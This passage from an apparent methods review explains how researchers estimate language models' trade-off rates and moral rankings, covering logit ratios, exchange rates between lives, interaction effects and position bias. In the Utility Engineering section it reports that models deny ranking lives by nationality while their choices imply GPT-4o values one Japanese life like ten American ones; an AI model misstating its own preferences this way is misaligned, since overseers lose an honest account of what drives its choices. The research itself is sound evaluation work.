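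The ratio also has weaknesses. Rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, so no two differed by more than HK$1,600. The figure for Llama is outside that range and relies on the assumption that each extra dollar would continue to matter equally. Reusens and colleagues also fitted and evaluated the formula on the same choices, because they aimed to explain those choices rather than predict new ones. They left out four smaller models whose results made no economic sense, for instance because the model seemed to prefer higher prices or always took the first room. Their results therefore show only that some models have interpretable trade-off rates.

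A ratio is also uninformative when the respondent doesn't really trade one thing for the other. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. Price alone predicted every choice, so Reusens and colleagues could not estimate the logit formula or calculate a willingness to pay. When the user was on a business trip and the company was paying, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562 a night. The estimate is so large mostly because price had almost no influence on the choice, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero.

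### Choosing between lives

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, used ratios to compare a model with people. They wrote 28 life stories and randomised details such as the main character's income, age at death and hardship at work. Almost 3,000 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same choices and told it to answer as a person would, so the results show what it predicts people prefer, and not necessarily any preferences of its own.

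Abdel Haq and colleagues regressed the choices on the differences between the two lives and divided each coefficient by the income coefficient. The effect of random answers cancels out of these ratios too. This matters because the researchers estimate from repeated questions that people answered as if at random 30% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 9%.

GPT-5.4's coefficient was 1.84 times the human one for longevity and 1.27 times the human one for income. Its valuation of a longer life in terms of income was therefore $1.84/1.27\approx1.45$ times the human one. By the same calculation, its valuation of avoiding hardship at work was about 30% below the human one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

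These are ratios of average effects, like ratios of AMCEs, and they can be far from the true trade-off rate when one attribute almost entirely determines the choice. That is less of a concern here because the stories also differ in family, friendships, career and much else, and no single detail dominates.

When GPT-5.4 could reason before answering, the correlation between its choices and a random person's rose from 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.22 between two people. But its trade-off rates moved further from the human ones, to about 125% above them for longevity and 75% above for hardship. Both can happen because predicting a choice only requires knowing which life a person would prefer, and many different trade-off rates give the same answer.

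### Ten American lives

The most widely discussed trade-off rates come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They didn't vary attributes at all. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or receiving $5,000, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. Each model answered each question 20 times, ten times in each order. The researchers gave every outcome a utility with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and fitted these numbers to the choices with the formula

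$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This works much like the logit formula, except that some outcomes can have noisier utilities than others. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of held-out pairs. The same procedure got 50.3% when the answers were random.

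To derive exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes of the form "N units of X", for example a number of lives saved in a given country. They fitted a curve for each country,

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o was willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked directly, models deny ranking lives in this way.

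An exchange rate of ten can come from weak preferences as well as strong ones. If the two countries' curves have the same slope $a$, the rate is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. Suppose a model is nearly indifferent to nationality and to the number of lives, picking one Japanese life over one American life 59% of the time, and ten lives over one in the same country also 59% of the time. Its exchange rate is ten. A model that made both choices 99% of the time would have the same rate, even though its preferences would be much firmer. Dividing by the slope cancels the noise and makes the rates comparable, but it also removes the information about how firm the preferences are.

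*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) raises a different objection, that the response format forces the model to express a preference. When GPT-4o rated the relative value of lives from different countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, its ratings formed a hierarchy of countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it consistently valued the lives equally.

Mazeika and colleagues' partial reply is that their method can detect indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When the amount was $10,000 or $1,000, it chose the same option in either order. Averaging over both orders turns constant "A" answers into a 50–50 split, which improved the utilities' predictions of held-out choices for a wide range of models. The differences in value between countries are therefore unlikely to be just a side effect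 of always answering "A".

The fitted rates could still come from a tie-breaker. A model might consider all lives equal, always save more lives if it can, and use nationality only when the numbers are the same. If an experiment offered only groups of 1, 10 and 100, this model's choices would fit any exchange rate between 1 and 10. A direct test would offer one Japanese life against two, three or five American lives, where a model with a true rate of ten would still save the one Japanese life.

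Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, cast doubt on the numbers in another way. They asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, a payment of $20 should make up for swapping the first for the second. The models' judgements violated such conditions, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise those judgements. The judgements were about somebody else's preferences, so they don't refute Mazeika and colleagues' results. But they show why predicting choices well may not be enough to establish exchange rates, which depend on the distances between utilities and not only on their order.

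### From choices to other behaviour

Held-out accuracy depends on both the model and the set of choices. Tim, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, fitted Bradley-Terry rankings of 3,302 values to models' replies to chat requests that each set two values against each other. The rankings predicted 88.1% of held-out comparisons for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini. For GPT-4o the figure was 63.9%, far below the 92.0% in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment. Part of this gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Many random pairs of outcomes are easy to choose between, like the mug and the $5,000, and the majority of 20 answers is easier to predict than a single open-ended reply.

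Utilities that predict a model's choices very well may not predict its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted the same kind of utilities to seven models and used them to predict held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either near the top or near the bottom.

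Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the better outcome 51.2% of the time, no different from chance. The models were capable of better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to perform well. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no cause, so they didn't simply ignore the outcome.

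Mazeika and colleagues found more agreement between fitted utilities and other behaviour when that behaviour was also a choice. They asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Fitted utilities may therefore be a reasonable guide to what a model will choose but a poor guide to how hard it will work to get it.

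Refusals are another exception. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values the model ranked highly, but this generally didn't make the model more likely to comply. He suggests that training may have given the models something like hard rules about refusing, which override their other values. Under an additive rule, enough of one value can always make up for another. If the models follow hard rules instead, a value's effect depends on whether one of those rules applies.

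## Interactions and the mix of cases

A hard rule about refusals is an extreme example of an interaction, which is a difference in the effect of one attribute that depends on the level of another or on the context. Interactions make averages hard to read because opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose a model decides which of two patients gets a scarce treatment. If the treatment is an organ transplant, being young instead of elderly raises a patient's chance of getting it by 0.4. If the treatment is a flu vaccine, being young lowers the chance by 0.4. (There could be good reasons for this, since a transplant gives a young person more years of life and flu is more dangerous for the elderly.) In an experiment with as many vaccines as transplants, the AMCE of young against elderly is

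$$0.5\times 0.4+0.5\times(-0.4)=0$$

If 90% of the cases are transplants, it is

$$0.9\times 0.4+0.1\times(-0.4)=0.32$$

Someone who saw only the zero would conclude that the model ignores age, and someone who saw only the 0.32 would conclude that it strongly favours the young. More data wouldn't help, because a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the same average. Ham, Imai and Janson explain in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) that a narrow interval containing zero shows that an attribute has a weak average effect, not that it has no effect.

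The treatment in this example is part of the context, not an attribute of either patient. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) warns that analysts can't simply treat context variables as extra attributes, because researchers don't randomise them independently in the way they randomise attributes.

### Realistic and unrealistic candidates

Most researchers give every level of an attribute the same frequency. In a review of political science articles from 2014 to 2018, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% did so. They distinguish the resulting average from the one a researcher would get with the profile distribution of a target population, such as real politicians. The gap between the two is

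$$\sum_{c}\,(\text{effect in case } c)\times(\text{target frequency of } c-\text{experimental frequency of } c)$$

For the patients, the gap is $0.4\times(0.9-0.5)-0.4\times(0.1-0.5)=0.32$. It is zero if the effect is the same in every case or if the two sets of frequencies are equal.

De la Cuesta and colleagues tested how much this matters using an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 Americans each chose between ten pairs of political candidates with thirteen attributes. Two thirds of the Republican candidates in the experiment were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights, compared with only three of the 296 Republicans in the 2017–2019 Congress. The table shows the effect of being a woman, in percentage points, with the original profiles and with profiles that resemble each party's members of Congress.

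| Office | Original profiles | Like real Republicans | Like real Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | −0.1 | −2.0 | +5.7 |
| Congress and presidency together | −1.3 | −2.2 | +2.6 |

Ono and Burden concluded that voters discriminate against women who run for president but hardly at all against women who run for Congress. With realistic profiles, women have a disadvantage as Republican candidates for Congress and an advantage as Democratic ones. The candidate's party accounts for less than a fifth of the difference between the original estimate for Congress and the estimate for realistic Democratic candidates. The rest comes from many small interactions between gender and other attributes, such as views on military spending.

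These figures are less certain than they look, because no voters saw the realistic candidates. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a regression with all two-way interactions to the original answers, treated it as the truth and simulated new experiments. When they combined both offices and estimated the effects directly from the original answers, the confidence intervals were about three times as wide. The intervals ran from −6.4 to 0.6 for Republicans and from −0.2 to 5.9 for Democrats, so both just included zero.

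The immigration experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have the same problem. Both models favoured women on average, but the advantage could be larger or smaller among real applicants if it depends on profession or country of origin.

### Measuring an interaction without a baseline

The simplest way to look for an interaction is to estimate the effect of one attribute only among profiles with a given level of another, as Hung and colleagues do. Comparing many combinations requires a measure of how much each one adds beyond the separate effects of its attribute levels. Suppose a model chooses patients at the following rates, and all six combinations are equally common.

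| | Mild illness | Moderate illness | Severe illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Elderly | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Being young adds 0.30 for severely ill patients and nothing for the others, an average of 0.10.

The conventional measure takes the effect of age at the patient's level of illness and subtracts the effect of age at a baseline level. The interaction for young, severely ill patients is therefore $0.30-0=0.30$ if the baseline is mild illness, but $0.30-0.30=0$ if it is severe illness. Every combination that includes a baseline level has an interaction of zero by construction, which is awkward for attributes such as religion or occupation that have no natural baseline.

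Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, propose the average marginal interaction effect, or AMIE, which subtracts average effects instead. For levels $a$ and $b$ with baselines $a_0$ and $b_0$,

$$\text{AMIE}=\big[\bar Y(a,b)-\bar Y(a_0,b_0)\big]-\text{AMCE}(a,a_0)-\text{AMCE}(b,b_0)$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average outcome for a combination. If the baseline is an elderly patient with a mild illness, the AMIE for young, severely ill patients is $0.55-0.10-0.40=0.05$.

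| Baseline | Young and severe | Elderly and severe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly and mild | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Elderly and severe | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Changing the baseline still changes each AMIE, but not the difference between any two. The averages run over all the levels, so a new baseline adds the same constant to every AMIE, and the constant cancels in the difference. With the conventional measure, the same difference would be 0.30 for the first baseline and zero for the second.

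The AMIE depends on the profile distribution, as Egami and Imai emphasise. If 80% of patients were severely ill, the average effect of being young would rise from 0.10 to 0.24, and the AMIE would fall from the 0.20 in the table to 0.06. With either mix of patients, the two add up to 0.30, the effect of being young among the severely ill.

Egami and Imai applied their method to an experiment by Carlson, in which Ugandan villagers chose between presidential candidates. Belonging to the voter's own ethnic group raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 5.3 percentage points on average. The effect was 10.7 points for members of parliament with a good record and almost zero for those without one. Saying that these voters give ethnicity a weight of about five points would therefore be wrong for both kinds of candidate.

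### Comparing two models

The choice of baseline can also distort comparisons between groups of respondents, including comparisons between models. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley showed this in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (2020), using published political science studies. Each AMCE is relative to a reference level, and two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, may disagree about that level too. The difference between their AMCEs can therefore be a misleading measure of how much they disagree about the attribute, though researchers often use it as one.

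Suppose two models choose patients at these rates, depending on the patient's occupation.

| | Doctor | Clerk | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Models A and B both choose doctors 60% of the time and differ only in how often they choose clerks and students. With clerks as the reference level, the AMCE of being a doctor is 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, so B seems to favour doctors more. Using students as the reference level reverses the two figures, so A seems to favour doctors more.

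Leeper and his co-authors recommend comparing marginal means, which have no reference level. To test whether the groups differ at all, they recommend comparing a regression that gives each group its own effects with one that doesn't. The result doesn't depend on the reference level. Takemoto's distance between models and people avoids the problem because each of its nine attributes has only two sides. Reversing an attribute changes the sign of both the model's effect and people's, and squaring the difference between them removes the sign. The immigration experiment has attributes with many levels, so a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a single country or profession could depend on the reference level.

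Two models can have identical marginal means but different preferences. The model that favours the young for transplants and the elderly for vaccines has the same marginal means, in an even mix of the two, as a model that ignores age. Goplerud, Imai and Pashley (2022), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments*, make a similar criticism of subgroup comparisons. Their method instead groups respondents by their whole pattern of effects, including interactions. They applied it to the survey of 1,407 Americans on which the immigration experiment was based. Country of origin had little effect on average, except that respondents were less likely to admit Iraqis. But one relatively prejudiced group appeared to discriminate against immigrants from non-European countries.

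### Interactions that come from the scale

As in the boat example, a respondent who simply adds up points can still produce interactions in choice probabilities. For the noise-free chooser with weights of 3.1, 2 and 1, the AMCE of the second attribute is 0.25 when the profiles are evenly mixed. Now suppose 90% of profiles have the first attribute. The second attribute matters only if the profiles tie on the first, which now happens in $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of tasks instead of half. Within those tasks its effect is 0.5, so its AMCE rises to

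$$0.82\times 0.5=0.41$$

The weights are the same as before. The AMCE of the first attribute is still 0.5, so the second attribute seems to have gone from half to about four fifths as important as the first.

An analyst who searched this data for interactions would also find a large one, even though the second attribute is worth two points to every profile. The second attribute has an effect of 0.45 for profiles with the first attribute, because 90% of their rivals tie with them, but only 0.05 for profiles without it. The analyst could wrongly conclude that the chooser cares about the second attribute only when the first is present.

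Noise doesn't remove the problem. Under the logit formula with $\sigma=1$, one extra point raises an option's chance of being chosen from 50% to 73% if the options were otherwise equal, but only from 95% to 98% if the option was already three points ahead.

The relevant scale depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how often a model will favour young patients needs effects on probabilities, and the interactions are real on that scale. For a claim about values, an interaction matters only if the number of points changes. A researcher can test for this by adding interaction terms to a logit formula, as long as the formula describes the noise well. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, allowing for interactions hardly improved the predictions.

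### A treat or a routine purchase

In other experiments, the weights themselves seem to change with the context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, such as a chef's knife. A short cue before the question presented the purchase as a pleasure or a practical matter. One pair of cues contrasted a treat after a small reward with an ordinary purchase made for no special reason. Every model chose the premium version more often after a pleasure cue, and on average the rate more than doubled.

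A cue could have this effect by giving premium products a fixed bonus, without changing how much price or quality counts. To test this, Sun and colleagues raised the premium price in steps up to double and, separately, varied the quality of the premium product's description. For the ten models whose token probabilities they could use, they fitted a formula whose main terms are

$$\ell=\beta_H H+\beta_R\ln r+\beta_{HR}\,H\ln r$$

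Here $\ell$ is the difference between the model's log-odds for the premium and standard options, $H$ is 1 after a pleasure cue and 0 after a practical one, $r$ measures the relative price or quality, and $\beta_{HR}$ is the interaction. Since the outcome is in log-odds, a fixed bonus would leave $\beta_{HR}$ at zero, even for choices already close to certain.

Theory and earlier studies suggest that a pleasure cue makes people less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, while 12% showed the opposite of both and 62% showed only one of the two changes. For example, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 became more sensitive to both price and quality when the cue told it to focus on how the product would improve the user's experience, but less sensitive to both when the cue said the shopper was curious or considering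 an upgrade. The comparison with people is indirect, because Sun and colleagues didn't give human participants the same questions.

All ten models preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue, but how much quality it took to justify a higher price depended on the cue. A trade-off rate measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to another. Without a cue, the models' premium choice rate was on average 2.8 times closer to the rate after a pleasure cue than to the rate after a practical one, so an experiment with only neutral prompts would give a poor idea of what the models choose for practical shoppers.

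Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may be inferring what the shopper wants. If so, the weights partly reflect a guess about the user, and it would be reasonable for them to change. But this doesn't easily explain why the cue about the user's experience made one model less sensitive to both price and quality and another more sensitive to both.

### Adding attributes

Fu and Li assume that the weights of the attributes a respondent considers always sum to 1, so they predict that effects will shrink as a vignette gains attributes. Under this assumption, if the attributes in an experiment together carry only 40% of the weight in a real decision, each effect is $1/0.4=2.5$ times as large as in the real decision.

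Across 67 experiments in which people judged political candidates, gender had a smaller effect in the experiments with more attributes. Such experiments differ in many other ways, so Fu and Li also ran their own with 1,200 Americans, whom they randomly split into five groups.

| Number of attributes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of gender | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

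Fu and Li think the change of sign is due to salience, people's tendency to give more weight to whichever attribute stands out. In a second experiment, the two candidates could differ only by neighbouring levels, such as ages 52 and 60, which should make any one attribute stand out less. The effect of gender was then positive in all five groups, though it varied irregularly between 0.10 and 0.45.

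Part of the shrinkage would happen even if nobody's attention or weights changed. If the noise-free chooser saw only its third attribute, that attribute's AMCE would be 0.5. Adding the second attribute would halve it to 0.25, and adding the first would halve it again to 0.125. This dilution comes from the averaging, so it should affect language models as well as people.

An average over several people can change sign even if each person's weights stay fixed. If the five voters from the earlier example saw only the candidates' gender, three would choose the man and two the woman, and the AMCE of male against female would be +0.1. With party added and the profiles drawn independently, the AMCE is −0.05. The sign can't reverse for a single respondent with fixed additive weights, so a reversal in a single model would be stronger evidence that its weights had changed.

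Respondents may also infer a missing attribute from the ones they can see, and choose accordingly. De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Peterson that always showed a candidate's party and randomly hid or showed nine other attributes. Sharing the voter's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 62 percentage points if each other attribute was visible 20% of the time, and by about 38 points if each was visible 80% of the time. Most of the drop came from showing the candidates' positions on abortion and government spending more often. Voters apparently used party as a proxy for these positions when they were hidden, much as a model might use age to estimate remaining years of life.

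Some effects are more stable. Fu and Li reanalysed an experiment that described hotel rooms by 4 to 22 attributes. The effects of the view, the towels and the internet connection were fairly stable, and the internet connection was always the most important attribute. The effects of the pillows and the menu changed sign between versions, although few of the estimates were precise enough to rule out chance. Fu and Li recommend concentrating on attributes that dominate the decision and leaving out irrelevant ones, which can attract attention just because they are unexpected.

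### When an average is good enough

If the interactions are small on the relevant scale, an average is a fair summary for almost any mix of cases. For example, if the effect of age lies between 0.20 and 0.25 in every case, its average stays within that range under any profile distribution. In the candidate experiment, gender hardly interacted with anything else in presidential races, so the original and realistic averages were similar even though the profiles were very different. But checking one interaction at a time isn't enough, because many small interactions added up to a large change in the congressional results.

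Even with large interactions, an average can correctly predict the overall effect if the experiment's mix of profiles matches that of the target setting. If 90% of a hospital's decisions are about transplants, 0.32 is the right average effect of being young, though it would be badly wrong for every vaccine decision.

The best way to match the target is to draw the profiles from it in the first place. If a researcher knows only how common each level is, and not how levels combine, de la Cuesta and colleagues suggest drawing each attribute separately at its real frequency. This gives the right average as long as no interaction involves three or more attributes. Reweighting an existing experiment is also possible but wastes data. They measure the loss by the effective sample size,

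$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

where $w$ is the weight of each observation. Reweighting 1,000 evenly split cases to a 90–10 split gives weights of 1.8 and 0.2, and the sample is then worth only 610 cases. With five independent attributes that all need the same correction, it is worth about 84. New answers from a model are usually cheap, so running the experiment again with realistic profiles is often the better option.

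Some experiments have no obvious target distribution. For example, nobody knows how often a self-driving car with failed brakes would have to choose between an executive and a homeless person. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend estimating the AMCE under several plausible distributions in such cases. If its sign changes between them, a single average can't describe the model's preference.

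## Wording, order and pooled answers

An average can also change when only the presentation of the cases changes. A model that prefers to save the larger group should do so whether the prompt calls that option "Case 1" or "Case 2". If its answer depends on the label, the average may not reflect a stable preference.

### The Moral Machine with new labels

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested this on Takemoto's first Moral Machine study of language models. Using Takemoto's code, they gave 50,000 dilemmas to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and got almost the same effects as the original study. They then gave it the same dilemmas with the labels swapped (so that "Case 2" came first), with the two descriptions swapped, and with "(A)" and "(B)" as labels.

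With the letters as labels, Llama 2 nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed. The reversal was suspicious because a model that always answers (B) should show no effects if each level of an attribute is equally common under both labels. Oh and Demberg checked the program that generated the dilemmas and found that the levels were spread very unevenly between the two labels.

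| Attribute | What "Case 1" saved more often | Share of dilemmas | Effect if a model always answers "Case 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | the larger group | 75% | 0.5 for larger groups |
| Species | pets | 75% | 0.5 for pets |
| Age | the elderly | 76% | 0.5 for the elderly |
| Social status | people of high status | 75% | 0.5 for high status |
| Fitness | fit people | 74% | 0.5 for fit people |
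| Gender | men | 75% | 0.5 for men |
| Relation to the car | passengers | 100% | 1 for passengers |
| Intervention | those saved by swerving | 100% | 1 for swerving |
| Law | neither | 50% | 0 |

The last column follows from counting. In 100 dilemmas about number, "Case 1" saves the larger group 75 times and the smaller group 25 times. A model that always answers "Case 1" therefore has an effect of $0.75-0.25=0.5$. This would look like a strong preference for larger groups, even though the model's answer doesn't depend on what the dilemma says.

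More generally, suppose a level sits under "Case 1" in a share $a$ of the dilemmas, and a model answers "Case 1" in a share $s$ of them regardless of the content. The apparent effect is

$$\text{AMCE}=(2a-1)(2s-1)$$

It disappears if either the layout or the model's use of the labels is even.

Under the original labels, Llama 2 seemed to favour larger groups, the elderly, high status, fit people, men, passengers and swerving. All seven match the table. But the model chose "Case 1" in only 53% of its valid answers. If that bias was the same in every kind of dilemma, it would explain effects of only 0.03 on the character attributes and 0.06 on relation to the car and intervention. Larger effects must have another explanation, such as a bias that varied between kinds of dilemma.

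A label habit could matter more for GPT-4, which answered "Case 2" in about 64% of its valid answers even after Oh and Demberg had balanced the dilemmas. In the original layout, a preference of that size for one label would by itself produce an effect of about 0.29 in favour of pedestrians over passengers, roughly three times the human effect. But a label habit in that layout can't explain the GPT-4 models' effects of more than 0.9 for species and number, because it could produce an effect of at most 0.5 and couldn't produce effects in favour of humans and larger groups at the same time.

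The sudden reversal in Gemini 1.5 Flash, from usually saving the passengers to usually saving the pedestrians, looks less secure. If bin Ahmad and Takemoto's dilemmas had the same layout, saving the passengers always meant answering "Case 1", so a change in which label the model tended to choose would have produced the same reversal.

### The same models with balanced dilemmas

Oh and Demberg rewrote the program so that every level was equally likely under each label, and tested a larger set of models. The two OLMo models chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of dilemmas, so their effects were close to zero on many attributes. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had fairly clear preferences on several attributes, but many of these differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. The models showed no clear preference on fitness or intervention.

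The researchers then gave four models the balanced dilemmas in 16 wordings, which varied the labels, the order, the punctuation and a few phrases. The table shows how often a model switched from the group it had saved under the original prompt.

| Model | Letters as labels | Labels swapped | Descriptions swapped | Same answer in all 16 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
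| Mistral 7B | 38% | 10% | 78% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 39% | 43% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 37% | 19% | 12.6% |

Llama 2 was no more consistent than random choice, since two coin tosses disagree half the time. Mistral's results fit a preference for a position better than the preference for a particular label that Oh and Demberg infer. A model that always chose "Case 2" would switch which group it saved whether the labels or the descriptions changed places, but Mistral switched often only when the descriptions did. Researchers still disagree about whether label bias or position bias is more common. According to *GYROval*, reordering the options is the only workable remedy when researchers can reach a model only through a company's interface and it returns only text.

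The instability varied by attribute. Oh and Demberg also selected about 1,000 dilemmas for each character attribute in which the two groups differed only on that attribute. For each dilemma, they compared the answers to the original prompt, a reworded version, and the reworded version with letters. For Llama 3.1 70B, the three answers were not all the same in 16% of the dilemmas about species, 22% for number, 45% for status, 59% for age and fitness, and 70% for gender. Three coin tosses would not all match 75% of the time. This model therefore had a fairly stable preference for humans and for larger groups, but hardly any stable preference for one gender.

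Oh and Demberg conclude that the models aren't capable of complex moral reasoning and that earlier conclusions about their moral judgements can't be upheld. The results support the second conclusion more directly than the first. A change of punctuation could sway a model that is nearly indifferent between a man and a woman, and near-indifference to gender is a reasonable moral position. The larger models could also follow the task. When the choice was between killing a group and sparing it, Llama 3.1 70B spared it 99% of the time with the original type of label and 94% with letters. Even so, it was right in all 16 wordings for only 65% of these easy questions.

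These models date from 2023 and 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The design problem persists in Ng and Kasneci's 2026 study of robots, which always made the larger, younger or higher-status party option A and corrected for this only afterwards. Their main test compares countries, so a tendency to answer "A" would largely cancel out if it were equally strong in every language, but if it were stronger in Japanese than in English, it would look like a cultural difference.

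### What balancing leaves behind

Balancing the order of the options removes the false effect from the average, but not from individual answers. Suppose a model picks the first option in 40% of tasks regardless of its content, and otherwise saves the larger group. It then saves the larger group every time that group comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. With balanced pairs, the average is 80%, for an AMCE of 0.6. But someone who asks once sees only one order, so the chance that the model saves the larger group is either 100% or 60%, not 80%.

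Newer models also show position bias. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to compare machine-learning research with a copy that contained a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 often preferred the original in one order but not in the other. In these cases, the explanation it gave with its correct answer identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. Position bias can therefore affect what a model notices or how it weighs what it notices, rather than just making it ignore the content and favour one slot in a fixed share of tasks.

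Balancing the order of the options does not remove other irrelevant influences. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* averaged each choice over both orders and still found that unrelated text before an ambiguous dilemma moved choice probabilities by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Three of the four models were small, but the fourth was GPT-4.1.

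### Looking for a ranking

Value weights require at least a stable order of the options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for such an order by checking whether models' judgments were transitive. Each vignette was one sentence about someone violating one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care); in another, a US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). The model had to pick the morally worse of two violations.

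Wasson and colleagues wrote out all 21 pairs of seven principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They tested five models between January and April 2026 and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly, without random sampling. They then applied three tests to each set.

Under the weak utility model, a single ranking predicts the AI's more probable answer in every pair. The high certainty model also requires the AI to follow that ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. The general random utility model allows several rankings, as if the AI picked one at random each time it answered.

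| Model | Single ranking | Single ranking with 90% certainty | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues describe this structure as partial and unstable, but it is far from random. A single ranking fit 60% of the sets, compared with the 0.24% expected if a coin flip decided every pair.

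The low score for mixtures does not necessarily mean that the models lack clear rankings, because the test is very sensitive when a model is almost certain. Suppose a model judges cruelty worse than cheating 99% of the time, and cheating worse than disloyalty 99% of the time. In any mixture of rankings that fits these answers, at most 2% can rank disloyalty as worse than cruelty. If the model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty only 92% of the time, it fails the test, even though it follows an obvious ranking more than 90% of the time in each comparison. Llama 4 had a set like this, which passed the 90% test but failed the mixture test.

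### Reversing the order

The more damaging result came from comparing the two orders, once for each model at each level of severity. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, swapping the two situations changed the ranking or, where no ranking fitted, the violations of transitivity. Only GPT-5.2 ever gave the same complete ranking in both orders, and it did so at two levels of severity.

This is a demanding standard, since two neighbouring principles changing places counts as a new ranking. At the highest severity, the only difference between GPT-5.2's two rankings was that authority and sanctity swapped fifth and sixth place. A shift in one probability from 0.51 to 0.49 can be enough to cause that. But some changes were drastic. Grok's rankings for the most severe violations, from worst to least bad, were:

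| Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|
| liberty | loyalty |
| physical care | emotional care |
| fairness | authority |
| sanctity | sanctity |
| emotional care | fairness |
| authority | physical care |
| loyalty | liberty |

The second ranking is almost the first one upside down. It is also the only ranking that Grok followed with at least 90% certainty.

A habit of choosing by position can produce such a pattern. If the experimenter keeps a list of the principles and, in each pair, shows the one higher on the list first, a model that always answers "1" will reproduce the list as a perfectly transitive ranking. Reversing the order within each pair would reverse the ranking. A set can therefore pass all three tests without the model having compared the violations, though this doesn't prove that Grok chose by position. Wasson and colleagues likewise treat transitivity as necessary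 but not sufficient for weighing moral values.

Differences in ranking between levels of severity are easier to defend. GPT-5.2 ranked sanctity fifth of seven when the violation was a drunk man propositioning everyone in a bar, and second when it was a morgue employee eating pizza off a dead body. Someone with stable moral views could well rank these acts differently relative to the alternatives. Wasson and colleagues accept that such variation may be reasonable. They consider a change caused only by the order more clearly undesirable, though they note that people's moral choices also reverse in this way.

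### A ranking that appears after pooling

Wasson and colleagues then averaged the answers, as many studies of models' values do. For each pair of principles, they took the mean of a model's 12 probabilities. Four of the five models, all except Llama 4, now passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, and the rest of their rankings were nearly identical.

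Gemini is the most extreme case, because none of its 12 sets fitted a mixture of rankings but their average did. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but in their detailed results its pooled ranking matches the one at the fourth level of severity, in both orders.

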